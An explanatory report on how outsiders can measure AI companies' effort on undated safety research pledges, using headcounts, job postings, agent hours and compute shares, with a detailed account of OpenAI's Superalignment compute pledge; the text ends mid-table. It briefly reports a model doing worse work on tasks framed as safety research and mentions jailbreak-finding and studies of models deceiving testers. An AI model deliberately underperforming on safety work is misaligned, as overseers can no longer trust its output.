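# Measuring the effort behind AI developers' undated safety research pledges

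## What undated safety research pledges promise and how effort can be measured

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, whether through misuse or through behavior their makers did not intend. Much of it takes place inside the companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies have publicly promised several times to do this research or to prioritize it. An undated pledge is a promise of this kind with no stated deadline, amount or criterion of success.

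Checking whether a company is keeping such a pledge requires knowing how much effort it puts into safety research. Outsiders cannot observe that effort directly, so they count observable proxies for it, such as published papers or employees with "safety" in their job titles. How useful a proxy is depends partly on what the company promised.

### The wording of four pledges

In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined a year later. The seventh commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems", including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy. Under it, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing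 AI safety research", protecting children and managing the risks of AI. In the commitment on red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses), they also promise to advance "ongoing research in AI safety", including research on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its decisions) and on robustness against misuse.

The word "ongoing" gives companies considerable latitude, since one that already had a safety team in July 2023 could plausibly keep the promise by carrying on as before. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force, but they set no date by which the research should have grown or produced anything.

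President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Some involve a recognizable product, such as a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, but even their wording is loose. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assessed the companies' safety work, argued in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that a bounty excluding many issues with models "arguably complies". The research commitment is looser still, because it does not specify a program that anyone could confirm exists.

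The G7 governments followed in October 2023 with a code of conduct for any organization that builds advanced AI, which becomes a company's pledge only once the company endorses it. Action 8 of the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is to "prioritize research to mitigate societal, safety and security risks", and also to make spending on effective ways of reducing those risks a priority. The explanatory text lists democratic values, human rights, children, intellectual property, privacy, bias and misinformation as possible research topics, and it extends the tools for managing risk to environmental and climate impacts. A company that studies copyright filters and a company that studies whether its models deceive their testers could both report their work under this action. Action 1 contains a weaker clause, under which organizations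 "should also endeavor to advance research and investment" on safety, interpretability and related subjects. The governments promised to develop proposals later for tools to monitor whether organizations follow the code.

The UK and South Korean governments announced the third text at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, with 16 signatories, including the Chinese company Zhipu.ai, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories affirm a list of current best practices, according to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents. One is to "prioritize research on societal risks posed by frontier AI models and systems", the White House phrase with "frontier" added. The signatories also undertake to "continually invest in advancing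 their ability" to assess risks, set thresholds for intolerable risk and keep below them, which is narrower than safety research in general. They promise "sufficient resources" for all this but do not say how to judge whether resources are sufficient.

In the Seoul text, the companies agreed to publish a safety framework (a document describing how they handle severe risks) by the next summit, in France, but they accepted no deadline for research. They also promised public transparency, except where disclosure would make the systems more dangerous or would reveal "sensitive commercial information" to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. A company could use that exception to withhold its safety budget or the size of its safety team. Before the French summit, OpenAI itself reported on how it had kept its promises, in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*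 (2025).

Companies have also made such pledges unprompted. OpenAI wrote in its Charter, which was published in April 2018 and covered that month by The Next Web (2018), "We are committed to doing the research required to make AGI safe". The Charter defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. On its face this is the most demanding of the four pledges, because it promises as much research as the task needs. It is also the hardest to check, because nobody knows how much that is, so nobody can show that OpenAI is doing too little.

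A company can also revise an open-ended statement. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to OpenAI's mission statement across nine annual tax filings, and the last version did not mention safety. According to *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman published five new principles in April 2026 that omit the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival close to building AGI.

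None of the four texts sets an amount or a deadline for research, defines safety research precisely enough to settle disputed cases, or appoints an outside checker. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 signatories on their public record. They found the White House wording "often vague" and noted that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor implementation. They recommended that future commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would count as reaching it. They also asked whether companies did anything they would not have done without the commitments. That is harder to answer, because even a full account of a company's safety research would not show what the company would have done otherwise.

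Some of this vagueness is defensible because research is unpredictable, and a company that promises a discovery by a given date may be unable to deliver it. But a company decides its own research budget and could state it. OpenAI came close to doing this when it promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured, a rare pledge with a number in it. In November 2026, it promised $2 million for outside research on AI and children, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*.

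Companies can also set deadlines, at least for well-defined problems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* includes a goal from February 2026, with a target date of January 1, 2027, to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). The method was aimed at the company's protections against chemical and biological weapons misuse, and it had to match or beat the combined findings of all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty. Anthropic warned at the start that progress "may be hard to predict", and reported the goal complete in October. It judged the result itself, but it had defined success beforehand, so observers can compare the outcome with that definition without knowing how many people worked on it. Undated pledges offer no such test, so observers measure effort instead.

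### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Input measures count what a company puts into research, such as staff, money or compute (the processing power used to train, study and run AI models). Output measures count what the research produces, such as papers or software tools. Outcome measures assess whether AI systems became safer as a result.

Effort is an input, and most of it would be visible in payroll records and computer usage logs, which companies keep private. Anthropic conceded in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that "the world can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". It released a few internal figures and said it planned to embed outside evaluators to verify such metrics. One figure showed that safety work used about 6% of research and development compute over a single week, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated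 Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). When a company releases no such figures, observers have to infer effort from its outputs.

That inference is weaker than it looks. The number of safety papers a company publishes in a year is roughly the product of three quantities:

papers published = researchers × papers written per researcher × fraction of papers released

A hypothetical company has 50 safety researchers who each write 0.8 papers a year, and it releases half of those papers, so it publishes 20. The next year it publishes 30. Any one of three changes could alone explain the increase. The company could have grown to 75 safety researchers, better software could have raised each researcher's output to 1.2 papers, or the company could have released three quarters of its papers instead of half. An outsider cannot tell from the publication count which change occurred,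 though only in the first case did the company assign more people to the work.

Companies decide what fraction of their research to release, and their policies change. In its Charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future", while sharing safety research would become more important. If that happened, a count of all its papers would understate its research effort in later years, and the proportion of safety papers might rise only because the company withheld more of its other research.

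Outcomes are an even less direct measure of effort. A company's models may become safer because a rival published a useful technique, or riskier despite a large safety program because their abilities grew faster. The first aim in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved", an outcome that is arguably what the public cares about most. Achieving it depends on many people outside the company, so the aim could fail even if Anthropic works hard, or be achieved by others if it does little. A poor outcome is therefore weak evidence that a company broke a promise to prioritize or invest in safety research.

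### Level and share

Even if an observer obtained a reliable input figure, it could be read as a level (the absolute amount a company gives to safety research) or as a share (that amount divided by the company's total).

If a company raises its safety staff from 50 to 100 while its total staff grows from 500 to 2,000, the level of safety staffing doubles but its share of total staff falls from 10% to 5%. The company would need 200 safety staff to keep the share at 10%. The share can also rise without any added safety work. If a company with 50 safety staff out of 500 lays off 100 people outside its safety team, the safety share rises from 10% to 12.5%.

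The verb in the pledge determines which figure matters. Prioritizing something means putting it ahead of other things, so a pledge to prioritize arguably concerns the share, and the growing company above would have trouble claiming that safety had become more of a priority. A pledge to invest may concern only the level, because any positive sum is an investment. Even the Seoul wording, "continually invest", requires only a positive sum every year.

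Safety research's share of a company's resources is an imperfect measure of its priority. A company might give its safety researchers priority access to chips and new hires, meet all their requests, and still spend far more elsewhere because training large models is expensive. It could then fairly claim to have put safety first despite the low share. A falling share is better evidence of low priority than a low share because it shows where the company directed its growth, but even then the safety team may have received everything it asked for.

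The reported share of compute also depends on which total it is measured against. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for slowing AI development by limiting what companies spend on making models more capable, includes an illustrative compute disclosure. Research without significant capability benefits takes 4% of all compute, capability research takes 64%, and most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. As a share of research compute alone, the 4% is about 6%. Two companies could therefore report different figures while devoting the same share of their total compute to this research.

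### Dual-purpose research and Goodhart's law

All these calculations depend on being able to tell safety research from other research, but the two often overlap. Dual-purpose research makes a model both safer and more useful or capable. A standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers and train the model to give answers that people rate highly. The method teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model a far better product, so a company would have commercial reasons to use it even without a safety pledge.

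In the earlier example of a company with 100 safety staff among 2,000 employees, suppose another 150 of the employees work on training of this kind. The company could truthfully report a safety share of 12.5% if it counts them as safety staff, or 5% if it does not.

Under Dean and Larsen's strict rule, compute with "any positive capabilities effects" counts as capability compute, even if it also benefits safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer to label too much work as capability work rather than too little, and they concede that the boundary is too fuzzy for any definition to track what improves capabilities. Both proposals aim to restrain capability research, so a strict rule suits them. A company advertising its safety effort has the opposite incentive and will favor a generous rule that counts work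 with both effects as safety work. The strict rule gives something like a lower bound on safety effort and the generous rule an upper bound, so a company would tell outsiders more by publishing both figures than by publishing either alone.

Incentives can also distort these measures. According to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure that becomes a target stops measuring well. If journalists or investors rank companies by safety headcount, a company can improve its rank by hiring researchers or, more cheaply, by retitling engineers it already has. Dean and Larsen warn that the disclosures they propose could be distorted in this way "without explicit deception", for instance when staff classify borderline capability work as something else. A proxy that nobody rewards may therefore be more trustworthy than a prominent one, and a proxy that worked well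 in the past may become less reliable once companies know that people are watching it.

### Three questions for every proxy

These difficulties reduce to three questions about any proxy: what it counts, what could change it without any change in effort, and what effort it would miss.

Anyone can count the safety jobs advertised on company websites, but this measures announced openings rather than people hired or research done. The count can rise with no new effort if safety researchers quit and the company advertises for replacements, so a shrinking team may look like a growing one. It can also rise if the company puts "safety" in the title of a job it would have advertised anyway. The count misses staff who move to safety work from other teams, research that the company pays outsiders to do, and work that AI systems do themselves. The last of these omissions is growing. Anthropic reported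 in its September measurements that AI systems had begun to automate more of their own development.

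## Counting safety staff

Researchers sign papers, list their employers on LinkedIn and appear on team pages, which makes them easier to track from public sources than computing budgets. Outsiders have therefore tried several times to count the people who work on safety at AI companies. The published figures for OpenAI alone range from about 15 to about 200.

### Two outside counts

In her March Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the people who focus on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employ. Mentat also lists roughly 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If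 Olson's total includes both figures, OpenAI accounts for more than half of it, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have about 170 between them, and the 3.4% average describes none of the four companies well.

Mentat describes Olson's counting method as undisclosed and points out that she does not define "safety", although alignment research, red-teaming, trust and safety, and policy are different jobs. Without her method, nobody who repeats the count in 2027 can tell whether a different total reflects a change at the companies or a change in the counting method. Olson called her figures "a rough estimate". She also compared investment in safety roles with "the money going into making their systems more powerful", which a headcount cannot measure. Because model training is expensive but may need few people, safety's share of spending could be well below its share of staff.

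Stephen McAleese has estimated the size of the AI safety field since 2022. For *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), he listed every organization he could find that works on technical AI safety and published his estimate of the full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each. One FTE is one person's full working time, or several part-timers who add up to it. He estimated 604 technical FTEs at 67 active organizations worldwide, plus about 500 in non-technical work such as governance and advocacy. His technical list gives Anthropic 40, Google DeepMind 30, OpenAI 15 and Meta 5, and it omits xAI. The four listed companies account for 90 FTEs, or 15% of his technical total. The UK government's AI Security Institute has 50, more than any of the four.

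McAleese found organizations with Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and compiles reports, and then visited their websites himself. He estimated the size of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its research output, and called the result an intuitive guess. At the large companies, he looked for teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He conceded that this could miss many employees who work on safety some of the time. For example, twenty researchers who each spend half their week on safety amount to ten full-time equivalents, but a search for full-time safety teams would miss all of them.

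Readers of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum raised several objections. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, said McAleese had really measured "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". This count leaves out people who do safety research at universities and companies without calling it that. It also includes employees of safety organizations who do other work, but the researcher expected the omissions to matter more. He added that Chinese groups were missing and that his own center had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 McAleese had listed. McAleese agreed that he was using employment at safety organizations as a proxy for the size of the field and asked for the names of groups he had missed.

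A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, found an overcount. McAleese had listed the center with 25 non-technical FTEs, but it studies AI ethics and the humanities broadly, and perhaps a quarter of its work concerned risks from highly capable AI. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each such organization worked on safety and may have guessed too high.

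These corrections give some idea of the margin of error. At the one technical group where an insider checked the number, the true figure was 80% higher. The same error at OpenAI would raise the count from 15 to 27, still far below 200.

McAleese's figures also cannot show whether a company expanded its safety team after making a pledge. He reported that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year, but his model assigns each organization its 2025 size for every year since its founding. It therefore gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year DeepMind began, and 30 in 2025. The growth comes from new organizations, and he accepted that the figures for early years are too high. Checking a promise from July 2023 would require staff counts from before and after that date, made in the same way.

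### Why one company can have 15 safety staff or 200

The figure of 200 has support from Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board and described the company's safety work in the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), a live update from the trial, lists the teams he included. Kolter is better placed to know than any outsider, but a director has an obvious reason to define safety work broadly when the company is in court.

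Two hundred is about thirteen times McAleese's 15. The counts date from different years, but hiring is unlikely to explain much of the gap, because another narrow count was close to McAleese's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on issues related to AGI safety and only about 16 remained. The company's Superalignment team broke up that same year.

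In date order, the four figures for OpenAI's safety staff are 30, 16, 15 and 200. Only the first two are comparable, because one person made both estimates using the same definition. The drop from 30 to 16 is therefore better evidence of a change in effort than any comparison with the 200, even though it relies on the memory of a critic who had resigned.

Most of the difference comes from which jobs count. The table compares McAleese's criterion with the teams Kolter listed. McAleese did not classify OpenAI's teams one by one, so the third column is inferred from his criterion.

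| Kind of work | What the staff do | McAleese's 15 technical FTEs | Kolter's list of OpenAI teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Study and train models so that they act on human values | Yes | Yes, the alignment team |
| Red-teaming and evaluations | Attack models and test them for dangerous abilities | Only full-time research teams | Yes, under safety systems and preparedness |
| Safeguards | Build the guardrails on products | Mostly no | Yes, under safety systems |
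| Model policy | Write the specification of how models should behave | No | Yes, the model policy team |
| Trust and safety | Find and stop abuse by users | No | In part, through investigations |
| Public policy and governance | Study and advise on rules for AI | No, a separate list has 10 | Not mentioned |

The trial update does not break down the 200 by team. If McAleese's 15 is about right for research, about 185 people do the other work on Kolter's list, such as building guardrails, running evaluations, writing the model specification and investigating misuse. Adding the 10 governance staff McAleese attributes to OpenAI raises his total to 25, which is still one-eighth of the 200.

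Some of the jobs Anthropic has advertised are hard to classify as safety research. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported in July that the company was seeking specialists in preventing weapons-related misuse, with pay in the middle to upper $200,000s. A spokesperson said such experts "stress-test our systems and bolster our defenses" before a model's release. An expert on nuclear materials who tests whether a model gives away dangerous information is clearly doing safety work. That work counts as research if it produces knowledge that others can use, but not if it only fixes one product.

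Which of the two definitions is right depends on the pledge. The White House commitment mentions "empowering trust and safety teams" alongside safety research, so most of Kolter's 200 arguably count toward it. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to do the research required to make AGI safe, so the narrower count fits that pledge better. Giving the figure of 200 in answer to a question about the Charter would be misleading, even though it is accurate as a count of staff.

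The share of employees who work on safety also depends on how total staff is defined. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information put OpenAI's workforce at roughly 4,500 in July 2026. On that total, 200 safety staff would be 4.4% of employees and 15 would be 0.3%. These shares are even harder to compare across companies. Epoch AI, a research group that compiles data on AI companies, cautions that many OpenAI employees hold support jobs, while Google's count of AI staff may leave out people in equivalent jobs.

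Suppose two companies each employ 50 safety researchers and 950 other researchers. One also has 1,000 people in sales and support, while the other leaves those jobs to its parent company. Safety researchers make up 2.5% of the first company's staff and 5% of the second's, although their research staffs are identical. Measuring safety staff as a share of research staff would avoid that problem, but it requires two private figures instead of one.

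Reorganizations make the counts harder to repeat. In August 2026, OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and reassigned its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). All the counts above predate the change, and Kolter's list still included the team. Anyone who now counts by team name will find fewer safety staff at OpenAI, even if every former member does the same job in another group.

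The change could also strengthen safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* argues that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on. Specialists in biological and cyber risk who sit with the engineers may have more influence on the product, but they may also end up spending their time on its deadlines. An outsider could not tell which had happened.

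OpenAI has described this kind of integration as deliberate. When Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, was leaving, research chief Mark Chen told employees it was important for safety work to be "integrated with frontier-model development", The Next Web reported. The more a company integrates safety work, the less meaningful a count of separate safety staff becomes. The company could reasonably report a lower number, because fewer people work on safety teams, or a much higher one, because more of its model developers now have some safety duties.

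### What job postings add

Job advertisements are public and describe the work, and outsiders can record them daily. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings, updated on November 25, 2026. An observer could use such an archive to see when a company began advertising for a kind of safety researcher, how long the advertisement stayed up, and whether the company added the word "safety" to a job it was already offering. The archive does not cover other companies, such as Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

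Research is a small part of hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI. In Epoch's analysis *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) classified job openings from early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related jobs made up 31% and 28%, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier. They did not report safety as a category. They reported that OpenAI's 21 chip-design openings were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 openings, with roughly 50 in research of every kind. Safety research would be some part of that 50, but the 50 would not include safety jobs in engineering or policy.

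Denain and Hutcheson caution that a team with 20 open roles could be large and growing, or new with nobody in it. One advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none.

Some job advertisements stay up for years. In August 2026, FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page from a job-alert service, listed an OpenAI opening for a researcher in robustness and safety training that was first posted 3.2 years earlier, and one for an alignment researcher that was 2.0 years old. FirstIn suggests that jobs stay open this long because the standard is high, the pay is wrong or candidates decline. OpenAI may equally be using one advertisement to recruit many people. A snapshot of its careers page would show one opening whether the company had filled the role twenty times or never.

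These figures depend as much as headcounts do on how jobs are classified. The newsletter post *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* sorted the openings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the help of an AI coding tool. Its safety category combines AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering, while alignment and interpretability fall under research. Safety staff therefore include an engineer who protects the company's servers but not a researcher who studies deceptive models. The post found the most safety openings at Anthropic, while those at OpenAI were mostly conventional security jobs. It also reported that OpenAI's alignment team was not publicly hiring, which is hard to reconcile with FirstIn's record of an alignment advertisement dating from 2024, unless OpenAI took it down for a time or the classifier missed it.

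An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, collected 3,156 job postings from 25 companies in May 2026 and divided them into finer categories. It found 18 openings at Anthropic in safety and alignment, 48 in trust and safety, and 25 in legal and compliance. Together these made up 21% of the company's openings, which implies a total of about 430. Anthropic's safety share is therefore about 4% if only safety and alignment is counted, 15% if trust and safety is added, and 21% if legal and compliance is also included. The site attributes this hiring to the demands of corporate and government customers, but job postings can't show why a company is hiring.

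By the same calculation, Google DeepMind's six safety and alignment openings were about 9% of its roughly 67 postings. Anthropic advertised three times as many such jobs, but they made up less than half as large a share of its openings. The data come from an unnamed compiler and cover a single month, so they are more useful for showing the effect of the categories than for ranking the companies.

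Postings are more useful for following one company over time, provided the same person applies the same categories. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reported in *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) that it had seen fewer safety-relevant postings at OpenAI over the previous year and more at Google DeepMind. Its staff screen each job with the same aim, to list only those that can contribute to a career spent reducing the largest risks. The drop at OpenAI could still reflect a change in how the staff judge the company, or OpenAI could have filled its vacancies and stopped advertising.

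### Headcount when AI systems do the research

Using headcount to measure effort assumes that people do the work, which is becoming less true at Anthropic. In September 2026, the company estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models, so the exact percentage should be treated with some caution, but rating error alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase in six months.

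Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. An agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's, and there is no agreed way to convert between them. If an agent hour were worth a tenth of a human hour, a team of 100 safety researchers, each with six agent hours for every hour they worked, would do the work of 160 people. If it were worth half a human hour, the same team would do the work of 400. A change in how good the agents are could therefore affect the team's output more than any plausible change in hiring.

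The share of staff who work on safety also doesn't show what share of agent hours goes to safety. A hypothetical company has 1,000 employees, 50 of them in safety, and its agents work as many hours as 6,000 people would. If all employees use agents equally, safety accounts for 5% of both human and agent hours. But if safety researchers run only two agent hours for each hour they work, their agents work as many hours as 100 people would, and safety's share of human and agent hours combined falls to about 2%, even though safety staff are still 5% of headcount.

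Equal numbers of AI agents could amount to less effort on safety research than on capability research. Agents do best on tasks with a clear test of success, and much capability research has one, such as whether a program runs faster. It is harder to score whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones. OpenAI also reported in November 2026 that one of its models did worse work on some tasks when they were framed as safety research.

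There is still a reason to count people. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck on what agents could accomplish. Even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced. If someone has to choose the questions and check the answers, the number of people qualified to do so limits how much safety research a company can complete, however many agents it runs. On this view, safety headcount measures the scarce input and matters more as agents become cheaper. The argument weakens the more companies let agents supervise other agents.

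Automation also makes a fall in hiring harder to interpret. Wilmers and colleagues report that junior positions have become a smaller share of Anthropic's technical hiring and that managers increasingly look for autonomy and judgment. A safety team that stops advertising for junior engineers may have lost its budget, or it may have given their tasks to agents. The use of agents can also grow far faster than headcount. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. At that rate, usage rises eightfold in a quarter, even if the team hires no one. Agents run on compute, so a company that moved safety work from people to agents would leave its safety headcount flat while the computing bill for that work rose.

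## Measuring the share of compute given to safety

A company's safety compute is harder to inflate than its safety headcount, because other teams can't use the processing time used for a safety experiment. But outsiders have to piece together safety's share of compute from leaks, a few company statements and estimates of how many chips each company has.

### Why compute is a telling input

AI research needs people to think of ideas and chips to test them on. Researchers without chips cannot learn which of their ideas are any good, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Tadepalli borrows an equation from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to describe how the two inputs combine (∝ means "is proportional to"):

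software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

The equation describes research that makes AI more capable, and nobody has shown that safety research follows it. If it did, a safety team that received a tenth of the compute it expected would make about 35% of the expected progress (0.1^0.45 ≈ 0.35), even if its headcount stayed the same. The company would need six to seven times as many researchers to make up the loss without adding compute.

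Even a small change in the share of compute given to safety involves a lot of money. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's committed spending on compute for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure. One percent of that is about $500 million.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, so extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two. If the lab takes it from customers, they lose services now, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If the lab takes it from capability research, those capabilities arrive later. Safety researchers then have more time to prepare for each one, but customers wait longer for better models and the world is exposed to the risks of each stage for longer. In Gan's model,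 which choice involves the smaller loss depends on how much customers would gain once the lab finished its frontier research. Because someone inside the company gives up chips either way, the allocation is good evidence of what managers actually prioritize.

### The Superalignment pledge

The best-documented test of this measure is a promise OpenAI made on July 5, 2023. The company announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Unlike most safety research pledges, this one specified an amount and a time frame. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according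 to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The words "secured to date" limit the promise to compute that OpenAI had obtained by July 2023. That limit was easy to miss. The South China Morning Post, for example, reported that the mission would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute power, which sounds like a permanent share of a growing total.

OpenAI was also unclear about who would get the compute. It began the announcement by saying it was starting a team and dedicating the compute "to this effort", which suggests that the team would receive it. But it later promised the compute to the problem of superintelligence alignment, called the team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute.

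The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the group. Days later, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), in which about half a dozen people familiar with the team all said it had never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. The team got its chips through a company budget that managers reassessed every quarter. When the team asked for extra capacity between budgets, managers routinely refused, even though its total was far below the promised share. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

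The sources were in a position to know, and they agreed on the main point. They spoke anonymously, and some may have resented the end of the team's work. But they risked their jobs or their equity in the company by talking, which makes casual exaggeration less likely. Leike supported their account under his own name when he wrote, after resigning, that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire chief executive Sam Altman and then lost his influence, while one said the team had been short of compute from the start. Kahn's report is therefore strong evidence that the team's share was well under 20%, but it doesn't show how far under, because none of the sources gave a percentage.

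The case also shows that measuring output can hide a shortage of compute. In December 2023 the team published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, so anyone counting papers would have thought the team was productive. But one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas.

According to the same source, nobody told the team whether OpenAI's pledge meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". It could also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. On this last reading, OpenAI could have given the problem very little compute until July 2026 and still kept the pledge. The four years end in July 2027, so on that reading it is too early to say that OpenAI broke the pledge.

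Early safety research can inform decisions that late research cannot. In Gan's baseline, a plan that diverts compute from customers to safety and spends it early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, within one point of the best rule Gan tested. Those percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan also tested plans that fix safety's share in advance, before anyone knows how well the research will work, and found that committing early makes the outcome only slightly worse unless the safety work also advances capability. This weakens the excuse that a company can't sensibly promise a share of compute when it can't predict the research's needs.

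In July 2024, five US senators sent OpenAI a letter asking whether it would honor its commitment to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources" to safety research (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked what steps it was taking if so, and what the actual percentage was if not. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company would continue to uphold the promise. Because the senators had asked for the percentage only if the answer was no, OpenAI avoided that question by answering yes.

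In his letter, Kwon described the pledge as a commitment to devote at least 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured to AI safety over a multi-year period. He said the company had always intended it for safety efforts across OpenAI, not for one team.

The 2023 announcement partly supports this account, since OpenAI wrote in it that many teams would contribute. But AI safety is a broader subject than superintelligence alignment. OpenAI had also written that the new team's work came "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If the company now counts that existing work toward the 20%, it can keep the pledge partly by continuing what it was already doing. The term "multi-year" is also less specific than four years.

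Kwon's written answer to senators deserves some trust, because a false answer could have serious consequences for an executive. His answer and the accounts of Kahn's sources could both be accurate, since the sources described what one team received and Kwon described what the company intended to devote to safety as a whole.

In 2026, a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI reported that the team received only around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. The investigation drew on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including memos that Sutskever had compiled. The figure agrees with the account Kahn's sources gave and is more precise. But Tech Brew does not attribute it to a particular document or person, or give a date for it, so it is unclear which total the 1% to 2% refers to. Tech Brew also quotes no response from OpenAI to the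 figure. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from destroying humanity), a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing."

### What a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute amounts to

Estimates of OpenAI's total compute allow the pledge to be expressed as a number of chips. OpenAI has disclosed that its computing fleet used about 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a method for converting power into chips. The method assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year resembled the mix that Nvidia sold, estimates the power each type of chip draws, and expresses the result in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. By this method, OpenAI had about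 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

A fifth of the 2023 stock, and its share of the later totals, is:

0.20 × 103,000 = 20,600

20,600 ÷ 386,000 = 5.3%

20,600 ÷ 1,700,000 = 1.2%

OpenAI could therefore have set aside a fifth of its 2023 compute for safety and kept it there while safety's share of its total compute fell to 1.2% within two years.

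As OpenAI grows, the amounts of compute it would owe under different readings of the pledge quickly diverge. The table gives these amounts, in H100-equivalents, for three readings.

| Reading of the pledge | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Share of end-2025 compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of all compute, growing with the company | 20,600 | 77,200 | about 340,000 | 20% |
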